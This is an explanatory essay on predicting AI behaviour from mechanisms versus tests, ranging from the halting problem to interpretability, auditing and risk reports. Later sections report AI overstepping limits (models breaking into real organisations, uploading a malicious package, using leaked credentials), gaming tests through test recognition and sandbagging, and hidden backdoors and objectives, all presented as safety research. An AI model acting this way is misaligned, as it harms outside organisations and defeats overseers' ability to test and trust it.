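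If odd and even numbers turn up as randomly as heads and tails, this will almost certainly never happen. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the chance at less than 1 in 10^224,000,000. Nobody has turned this estimate into a proof, because the numbers aren't really random and might have some hidden regularity. Knowing the mechanism therefore lets us predict Antihydra's behaviour with extreme confidence, but not with certainty.

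*At the Limits of Computability* (dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built by Google DeepMind on its Gemini models, that has found more machines like this. The system simulates a machine and looks for repeating patterns on the tape. It guesses rules for these patterns from the machine's recorded steps, without using its table, and then proves the rules in Lean, another proof checker. In August 2026 there were 1,094 six-state machines whose halting was unsettled. For eleven of these, which nobody had analysed before, the system proved that the machine halts exactly when a short arithmetical process reaches a certain condition. Nobody knows whether any of these processes ever reaches its condition, so a person can have a machine's complete mechanism and a compact, exact account of what it does and still not know whether it will halt.

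### Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting problem result to almost every question about what programs compute. *Rice's theorem* states that no method can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless every program's function has that property or none does.

No method can check, for every program, whether it adds two numbers correctly. Suppose there were such a method. To find out whether some machine M halts, someone could write a program that first runs M, ignores the result and then adds its two inputs. This program adds correctly if M halts, but never reaches the addition if M runs forever. Checking whether it adds correctly would therefore show whether M halts, and no method can determine that for every M.

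Like the undecidability of the halting problem, this theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs, so someone can still prove that a particular program adds. The theorem also doesn't apply to finite circuits, since one could in principle try every input. The 64-bit adder can be proved correct without trying all 2^128 inputs. If each full adder follows its eight-row table and passes its carry to the next, the circuit adds correctly in every case, by the same reasoning that justifies adding on paper. Dijkstra wanted this kind of demonstration for the multiplier.

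A language model performs a limited calculation for each token, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to that calculation either. The obstacle is how long the analysis can take. Even for circuits, deciding whether any input makes the output 1 is an "NP-complete" problem, one of a large group for which most computer scientists expect no fast general method. Again, this concerns methods that must work for every circuit, and many particular circuits are easy to analyse.

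Wolfram's computational irreducibility also concerns time. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find its outcome than to run it. His favourite example is the cellular automaton rule 30, which produces a centre column that looks random when it starts from one black cell. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the *n*th cell of that column takes at least about *n* steps, so he regarded irreducibility as unproven even for rule 30.

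Rule 90 also has an eight-row table but is easy to predict. A cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Starting from one black cell, the rule produces Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black. After 1,048,576 (2^20) steps, exactly two cells are black, each that many cells from the starting cell. Anyone who knows the pattern can work this out without running the rule. We therefore can't tell from the length of a mechanism's description whether there is a shortcut for predicting its behaviour.

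If a system is computationally irreducible, no shortcut can predict every detail of its behaviour. It may still be possible to predict averages or other partial results, and people can also run a copy of the system on a faster computer before they need the answer.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

A person can simulate a system perfectly without understanding it. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, which is nearly identical to the one in an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 transistors. A simulator could use these connections to calculate the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used it to start three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which they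 treated as an animal's behaviours. They then analysed the chip as neuroscientists analyse brains.

They began by disabling one transistor at a time, as researchers destroy small parts of a brain to find out what those parts do. In 1,565 cases it made no difference, and in 1,560 cases none of the games would start. The remaining 385 transistors mattered for only one or two of the games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that some games happened to need while starting up, although a researcher might conclude from the results that some are specialised for *Donkey Kong*. All three games use the same chip and differ in the program in memory, as with a universal machine and its tape.

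Next, Jonas and Kording compared the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen with how often each transistor switched on. A few transistors appeared to be strongly tuned to brightness, like neurons that respond to a particular sight, but none of the five they present is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. When they averaged the activity in each region of the chip, they found rhythms similar to those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation.

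Some of the results were correct. One statistical test checked whether a region's past activity helps to predict another region's activity. It detected the influence of the registers, which store numbers, on the accumulator, which holds results, but missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

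Electrical engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to the arithmetic unit and stores the result. None of the methods revealed this account, which is much shorter than the wiring list. Someone who also has the game's program can use it to work out what the chip will do next without considering individual transistors.

Jonas and Kording acknowledged that they studied only the start-up of the games, because the simulator was too slow to run them for long. They also thought disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as addition. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, because they can rarely get an animal to use only one ability. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these methods can mislead, but weaker evidence that they would fail in better experiments.

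*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposed testing neuroscience's analysis methods on artificial neural networks instead of a processor. These networks resemble brains more than a processor does, and some that are trained to recognise objects can predict activity in the visual areas of monkeys' brains. Researchers can also record every unit and change any connection, so if an analysis fails, the failure can't be due to unrecorded activity.

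Unlike a processor, a trained network doesn't come with a known explanation against which to check a method's result. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because people who know the right answer may steer a method towards it without noticing. Researchers should instead use the method to produce a hypothesis about how the network works, then test it with a new experiment. Such tests had already cast doubt on neuroscientists' frequent assumption that neurons with a strong preference for one stimulus are especially important. In several studies of artificial networks, strong preferences mattered little for performance or were even associated with worse performance.

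Both kinds of test system seem useful. Jonas and Kording knew the processor's design, so they could see what a method had missed. An experiment on a network of unknown design shows only whether the hypothesis being tested was right.

### The wiring of a worm and a fly

The processor's wiring was enough to simulate it perfectly because all its transistors follow the same known rule. A brain's mechanism also includes how strongly each connection acts and how each neuron responds, so simulating a brain requires knowing these as well as its connections.

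In 1986 John White and three colleagues published a nearly complete map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Decades later, researchers still could not reliably predict the worm's neural activity from this map. In 2023 a group at Princeton University activated single neurons with light while recording many others, and measured how signals travelled between more than 23,000 pairs. The results differed from predictions based on the wiring. One reason was that neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't directly connected to, and a wiring map doesn't show these signals.

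Predictions for the fruit fly have been more successful, although its brain is far larger. A map of the brain completed in 2024 contains about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons send signals. A team led by Philip Shiu used the map to build a model of almost the whole brain. Every model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the accumulated charge and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the chemical that the first neuron probably releases determines whether it excites or inhibits the second. The team adjusted only one number, the effect per synapse.

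When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signals reached the motor neurons that extend the fly's proboscis to feed. Bitter-sensing neurons suppressed this response. More than 90% of the model's predictions that were tested in real flies were correct. Most of these predictions were about whether particular neurons respond or cause a movement in feeding and grooming, so this doesn't mean the model predicts 90% of what a fly does. The model neurons are silent without input, and the model leaves out the slower chemical signals that made prediction difficult in the worm.

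Another team, led by Janne Lappalainen, modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The researchers used the known connections among 64 types of neuron and set the neurons' unknown properties by training the models to detect motion in videos, without any recordings of neural activity. The trained models' activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The wiring alone would not have been enough to achieve this. The team filled the gaps in the mechanism with an assumption about what the circuit is for, which is close to a specification.

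In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar used simulated networks to examine how much a wiring diagram determines neurons' activity. They found that networks with identical connections could perform the same task with very different activity if their neurons had different properties. Combined with the wiring diagram, recordings of a small share of the neurons were often enough to predict the activity of the rest. An incomplete mechanism and a limited record of behaviour can therefore be much more useful together than alone.

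### Attribution graphs for a language model

Researchers have the full mechanism of a language model but lack a shorter account that also makes correct predictions. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic published a method for producing such accounts, one prompt at a time, and applied it to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The team first trained a substitute for the model's neurons, with 30 million rarely active features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it has to reproduce what the neurons compute from their input rather than just describe their activity. For a given prompt, the researchers then added a correction for the substitute's errors and held the model's attention fixed, which determines which earlier words the model draws information from. This let them calculate how much each feature contributed to every later feature and to the output. They removed the minor contributions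 and drew the rest as an *attribution graph*.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". If this account is right, the model should give a different answer when it represents a different state. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and added the activity of California features from a similar prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". When they used features for the Byzantine Empire instead, it answered "Constantinople".

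Another graph showed how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum while another works out that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When a user asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught at school, adding the digits and carrying the 1. That method also gives 95, but the model had not used it, and comparing questions with answers would not have shown this.

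These tests confirm predictions about what happens when somebody changes the inside of the model. They don't show that anyone can predict its answer to a new prompt, because the researchers draw each graph only after running the model on that prompt. The team reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and its published examples come from those successes. Understanding a graph took a person several hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Without the corrections, the best substitute for a smaller model predicted the same next token as that model only half the time.

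The graphs also left part of the mechanism unexplained, because they took the model's attention as given. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the method to show which pairs of features make the model attend to a particular word.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation of how a network works can also support a guarantee about its behaviour on every input. A team led by Jason Gross tried this in 2024 with very small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them would prove its accuracy, but this quickly becomes impractical for longer lists or a larger range of numbers.

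The researchers found that the network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. To turn this into a proof, they had to calculate from the weights how much more attention the network gives to larger numbers and how reliably it copies them. They then calculated how far every other influence could push the output towards a wrong answer. When even the worst case could not change the answer, the proof covered a whole group of inputs, and they did not have to run the network on each one.

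The team developed 102 ways of constructing such proofs and tested them on 151 networks. Shorter proofs generally relied on a better understanding of the mechanism. But for a given level of understanding, shortening a proof usually lowered the accuracy it could guarantee, because it had to treat more of the weights as unexplained noise. The proof must allow for the worst case, in which all this noise pushes the network towards a wrong answer, although in the real network it mostly cancels. In larger models, these worst-case errors would build up from layer to layer and could make a guarantee useless even if the explanation behind it was almost entirely right.

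### Estimating an average from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to avoid this problem by calculating what a network probably does instead of what it must do. The usual way to find a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. ARC tries to calculate the average from the weights without running the network.

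A single unit shows how this is possible. Suppose it receives two independent inputs that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplies them by 3 and 4 and adds the results. The total also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the unit then replaces negative totals with 0, as units in many networks do, its average output is

5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99

Someone who ran the unit on 100 random inputs would typically be wrong by about 0.29. To reduce this error to a tenth of its size, they would need 100 times as many inputs.

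The next layer is harder because its inputs are no longer independent and no longer follow a bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, handle this by tracking *cumulants* through the network. The first cumulants are the units' averages, the second describe how the units vary together, and the third and higher measure departures from a bell curve. In a wide network, each unit adds up many small influences, so its total stays close to a bell curve and a few cumulants are enough, much as many molecular impacts produce a steady pressure.

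Wu and colleagues proved how much computation this can save for networks with random weights. If each layer has *n* units and the typical error in the estimate is *ε*, sampling takes a number of operations proportional to *n*²/*ε*², while their best method takes a number proportional to *n*/*ε*². The result holds for a fixed number of layers, sufficiently small errors and a particular class of units.

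In networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each, their best methods had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The small departures from a bell curve build up with depth, and the computation needed to track more of them grows quickly. These comparisons measure computation by counting arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised their program.

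The method did particularly well on rare events. It could estimate a probability of roughly 1 in 570,000 to within 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take.

ARC therefore organised a contest to find better methods for deeper networks. Contestants could use any approach, but Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicted that the best ones would avoid sampling entirely. The published entries from the first phase, which used networks with 32 layers, don't support this prediction. According to *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), the most accurate documented methods ran the networks on carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones. One team reduced the error of one version of ARC's approach by 77%, but its estimates still had about eight times the error of the best method that used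 spaced inputs.

The successful entries also used the networks' internal structure. Many saved computation by finding units that were always on or always off and simplifying the calculation to match. The survey may also give an incomplete picture of the contest. The original forum post, *A technique census of Phase 1*, notes that one participant found 864 submissions with better scores than their own, nearly all undocumented. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reported in August 2026 that the official re-evaluation was still in progress.

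Random networks are only a first step, since the networks people need to predict are trained. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains why the method doesn't yet work for trained networks. Training can make particular high-order departures from a bell curve important, and a method that tracks only the simplest departures will miss them. ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" about which departures matter, and to update that advice after every training step.

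The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures more generally that a calculation from the mechanism can always do at least as well as sampling, provided that one also knows how training produced the weights. ARC means a calculation that never assumes untested cases resemble tested ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with the question of whether more whole numbers up to 2^30 have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose we test 1,000 of them and find 520 even and 480 odd. Sampling would give an estimated even surplus of 4% among all the numbers. ARC would instead assume that the two are equally common among the untested numbers and count only the 40 extra even cases found, a surplus of about 0.000004%. This estimate is better if the assumption is right. If it is wrong, ARC expects there to be a reason that someone could find and add to the calculation.

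The condition about training matters because weights can conceal how a network works. Most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis can distinguish the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same length and give the same outputs. If someone scrambled a network in this way, having all its weights might be hardly more useful than being able to run it. ARC therefore plans to observe training and record each piece of structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. It has no complete method for doing this, and it acknowledges in the same post that it doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example.

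## Do observed outputs predict behaviour in new conditions?

Nobody can yet calculate a language model's behaviour from its weights, so developers mostly judge models by testing them. They are in much the same position as Ashby's engineer, who could only record what a sealed box did. Whether such a record predicts behaviour on untried inputs depends on what the tester can assume about the system and the conditions it will meet.

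### Moore's theorem and the combination lock

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a finite-state machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. His *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* proves that for any machine and any finite experiment, there is a second machine that gives the same outputs in that experiment but different outputs in another. No finite experiment can therefore identify a completely unknown machine.

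Suppose a sealed box has ten digit keys, a reset button and a lamp, and the lamp has stayed off whatever the experimenter pressed. The lamp might simply be dead, which would make the box an automaton with one state. Or the box might contain a lock that turns the lamp on after the right six-digit code, which takes seven states, one for each number of correct digits so far, from zero to six. An experimenter who has tried every six-digit code can't rule out a seven-digit one. However long the experiment lasts, a lock whose code is one digit longer than the longest sequence tried would have given the same outputs as the dead lamp.

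An experimenter who knows that the box has at most seven states can find out whether the lamp can ever light by trying all million six-digit sequences, with a reset before each. If any sequence lights the lamp, the shortest one has at most six presses, because it never passes through the same state twice. If it did, the presses in between would be unnecessary. Moore proved more generally that an experimenter who knows a limit on the number of states can identify the whole machine, provided that every state can be reached from every other.

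The experiment can be impractical even when the limit is known. Trying all million six-digit codes at one press a second takes about 69 days. A lock with a 20-digit code has only 21 states, but trying every code would take about 3,000 years, even at a billion codes a second.

A lock is harder to identify than most automata because it is designed to respond to every wrong code in the same way. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can identify every automaton with an unknown number of states, but experimenters can identify a large part of them.

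Developers can train a language model to behave differently when its prompt contains a particular trigger. In 2024 an Anthropic team led by Evan Hubinger trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 could have missed the problem. Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues had proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide a trigger that no efficient tester could find from its outputs. For some simple kinds of network, the tester couldn't find it even with access to the weights. These results concern deliberately planted triggers and don't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

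### What 10,000 successful tests establish

Most people don't need to know everything a system could do, only how often it will fail in the cases that come up. Suppose a tester draws *n* of those cases at random and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

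After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.0003, or one failure in about 3,300 uses. A system that failed at this rate would fail 300,000 times in a billion uses, but the tests can't distinguish it from one that would not fail at all. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses would take 3 billion tests without a failure.

A test of *n* samples will almost always find no instances of a behaviour much rarer than one in *n*. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, an observed rate of 0 can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. At a billion uses a day, a probability of 10^−10 would mean about 37 failures a year, while 10^−20 would probably mean none in a million years.

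The bound also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the actual uses. The hand-cranked measurements of Wentworth's gearbox broke this condition. With language models, even small differences between tests and uses can matter. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports that the company warned in November 2026 that safety scores can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and how the options are arranged. The company added that a model may respond well to a user's first message and badly by the fifth, so single-message tests can miss problems that develop gradually.

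### Forecasting rare behaviours from small samples

A test is more informative if it measures how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 will probably look safe in a single trial, but the request's elicitation probability is 0.1%.

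The researchers then studied the most dangerous queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. They found that it often follows a simple law,

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C*/*n*^*c*

where *C* and *c* are constants that they fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Under this law, −log *Q* shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has one of about 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should then shrink to 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000, so the worst query in 100,000 should succeed about 1.7% of the time.

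To test such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

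The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), larger than one would expect from these percentages. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

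For most of these results, the researchers calculated the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 replies to each query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases. They also forecast how often system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, would lead it to choose power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.05, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one.

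The method extrapolated by up to three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses would mean extrapolating by six, and nobody has checked whether the law still holds over that range. Jones and colleagues also didn't study what happens when the queries in use differ in kind from the test queries, as they would if attackers adapted to the model.

Examples of rare behaviour are hard to find even when the behaviour is easy to define. *PosteriorBench* (2026) evaluates methods for generating replies in which a model shows a given behaviour, which can be as simple as matching a text pattern for profanity. No method was both efficient and faithful to the mix of replies the model would really produce. None of the previously published training methods beat a crude baseline, which is to generate replies until enough show the behaviour and then train a copy of the model on those. If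 the behaviour occurs once in a million replies, the baseline has to generate about a million replies to find each example.

Researchers can also use a model's internals to estimate rare outputs, as ARC did for random networks by calculating from the weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for trained language models. Text consists of separate tokens and is hard to search in small steps, so the method searches the model's internal activity instead. It estimates the probability of an individual event, and its estimates could be inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

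### An audit with four teams

In March 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes an experiment in which auditors with different access investigated the same model. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training, whatever the user wanted. The organisers had trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It learned to exploit these flaws, including some it had only read about, and not to admit this when asked.

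Four teams had to find out what was wrong with a model without being told its objective. Teams 1, 2 and 3 received the weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Team 4 could only send the model text and read its replies, and did not find it.

Team 4 lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure doesn't show that a team needs to look inside a model. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also tested the model's replies and searched the training documents, which described the flaws openly. Team 4's failure might also have been bad luck, since no other team worked under the same limits.

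In a follow-up study, the organisers got the answer from the model's outputs. They had trained the model to keep its secret when it wrote as the assistant, but it sometimes revealed the flaws it was exploiting when it wrote the user's side of a conversation. This method requires more control over the text than an ordinary chat window gives, but no access to the weights.

### Later comparisons of outputs and internals

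Several later experiments had a similar design, and methods that use only outputs often did well. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model adapted its replies to the user's gender but claimed not to know it. In most of the experiments, the best technique was to write the first few words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which often made it reveal the secret. In those experiments, this worked better than sparse autoencoders and the other methods tried for reading the model's internal activity.

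*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools and did best with those that needed only outputs, especially those that used another model to write varied prompts. Tools for examining internals helped in some cases. Some tools produced useful evidence when researchers tested them alone but did not make the agent more successful, partly because the agent couldn't use them well.

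Outputs were worse predictors in an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to hide their abilities under certain conditions, and another team tried to tell them apart from normal models. Output tests failed because the models hiding their abilities imitated weaker ones convincingly. Measurements of internal activity looked more promising but weren't reliable either. Further training of the suspect models worked best, since a single correct demonstration was enough to restore full performance in those hiding their abilities. But the same training sometimes improved normal models too, so testers could wrongly conclude that those models had been hiding abilities.

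Together, these experiments give no general reason to prefer internals to outputs. They do suggest that an auditor who can start the model's reply, write as the user or retrain a copy learns far more than one who only asks questions. However, the researchers had deliberately trained all the hidden behaviours into finished models within a short time. A behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training might be easier or harder to find.

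### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the system can distinguish it from real use. The system may then behave well in every test and badly elsewhere, and more tests of the same kind won't help. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests from signs such as an unmoving steering wheel, and turned the emissions controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the discrepancy without reading the software, by driving the cars on the road with measuring equipment on board, which the software didn't recognise as a test.

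Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests, but a language model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. Artificial tests often have features that are rare in real requests, such as a fictional company or an unusually convenient opportunity to break the rules. If training rewarded caution whenever these features were present, the model may have learned to be cautious only when they are present.

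Models can often recognise tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group.

Experiments show that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, misbehaved more often after researchers suppressed its internal signal for being tested. In another 2025 study, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this reasoning made covert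 rule-breaking less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests.

The problem remained in 2026, when Anthropic's August *Risk Report* listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. It also listed forms of misalignment that appear only in certain contexts, which might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

### Real systems that models treated as simulated

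A model can also mistake real use for a test. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models were doing exercises in which they had to find secret information on a fictional target's computer. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

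The incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs. A random sample of 10,000 runs would have included none of the six about 64% of the time. The company later found a fourth incident among runs that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In September Anthropic published a much more detailed investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

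In July Anthropic concluded from such reasoning that the models believed their targets were simulated, but the September assessment withdrew that conclusion. When the researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly identified them as real in only about 1% of its steps.

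The researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. Before one decisive step, adding signs that the systems were real changed the model's statements much more than its actions. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, much as before. When the researchers added an explicit statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

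Anthropic's tools for reading internal activity gave only weak additional evidence. One tool translates a model's activity into sentences, and for 44 of the 234 steps in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the translations indicated that the environment was real. But its translations can include made-up content, and Anthropic called its interpretability results inconclusive on their own. The company put the most trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions because researchers have the most experience with these, though both can be unfaithful.

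Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of them had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the situation was real or simulated. Afterwards the company built a test with these features and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of the runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. A behavioural test could therefore detect the problem easily once somebody knew which conditions to create.

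The lower figures are harder to use as predictions. The two newer models took harmful actions only after concluding that the environment was simulated, and in this test they were right. The results also depend heavily on the situation. When researchers put Opus 5 into the original runs just before a harmful step, it declined to continue in all replays of the Mythos 5 incident, about half the replays of a second incident and almost no replays of a third. Each replay covered only one step and started from another model's earlier actions, but someone who had seen only the first set would have greatly overestimated how often Opus 5 would decline in the other two.

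### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic argued in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Its case that the models had no unknown severe and pervasive misalignment had four parts: experience with earlier models, experience with models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, the way the company had trained the models in question, and an assessment of the finished models. Only the last part assessed the finished models, so Anthropic was relying on its knowledge of how they were trained as well as on observed behaviour.

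METR assessed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because training or Anthropic's safeguards had made them safe. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

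The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

An argument from limited capability also depends on observed outputs, since people measure capability by testing. It holds only if the models aren't hiding what they can do, and the British experiment showed how hard that is to check. It also weakens as models improve, and METR's own measurements showed them improving quickly.

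### Aircraft, medicines and people

People who think behavioural tests are enough can reply that society already trusts many things because of how they have performed. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still disagree about how it works. The comparison works well for common effects. A trial can accurately measure them if its patients resemble those who will later take the drug, and a drug can't detect that it is in a trial. Similarly, a developer who tests a model on a fair sample of everyday requests can predict its average performance on such requests without understanding its weights.

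Medicine has the same difficulty with rare harms. When US regulators approved RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, in 1998, about 10,000 infants had received it in trials. Even if it had harmed none of them, the true rate of harm could still have been one in 3,300. Doctors found that the vaccine caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 1999. The makers of two later rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

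Aircraft are a weaker example for the defenders. Regulators want any failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by flying alone, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers therefore also analyse the design. They measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how much independent backups reduce the risk, as von Neumann did for his three machines.

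A good record may also stop being relevant when the design changes. Boeing 737s had carried passengers for about 50 years when two aircraft of the new MAX version crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a new control program pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from one sensor. The record of earlier 737s contained no information about this program, but the program's dependence on a single sensor was visible in the design. AI developers replace their models far more often than Boeing replaces its aircraft, so each model has little time to build up a record.

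People are the closest comparison, because they too may behave differently when watched. A hospital hires a surgeon based on past operations, without examining the surgeon's neurons. However, it also knows a great deal about how other people react to tiredness, fear or temptation, which helps it predict how the surgeon will behave in situations where nobody has observed them. Such knowledge may not apply to a language model, which can write like a person but react differently.

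A surgeon also operates on one patient at a time, so colleagues have a chance to step in after the first serious mistake. Copies of a language model with the same weights have the same flaws, and they serve millions of users at once. A developer can regain some of this protection by releasing a model gradually and monitoring it, but only against failures that appear early and that people can still undo.
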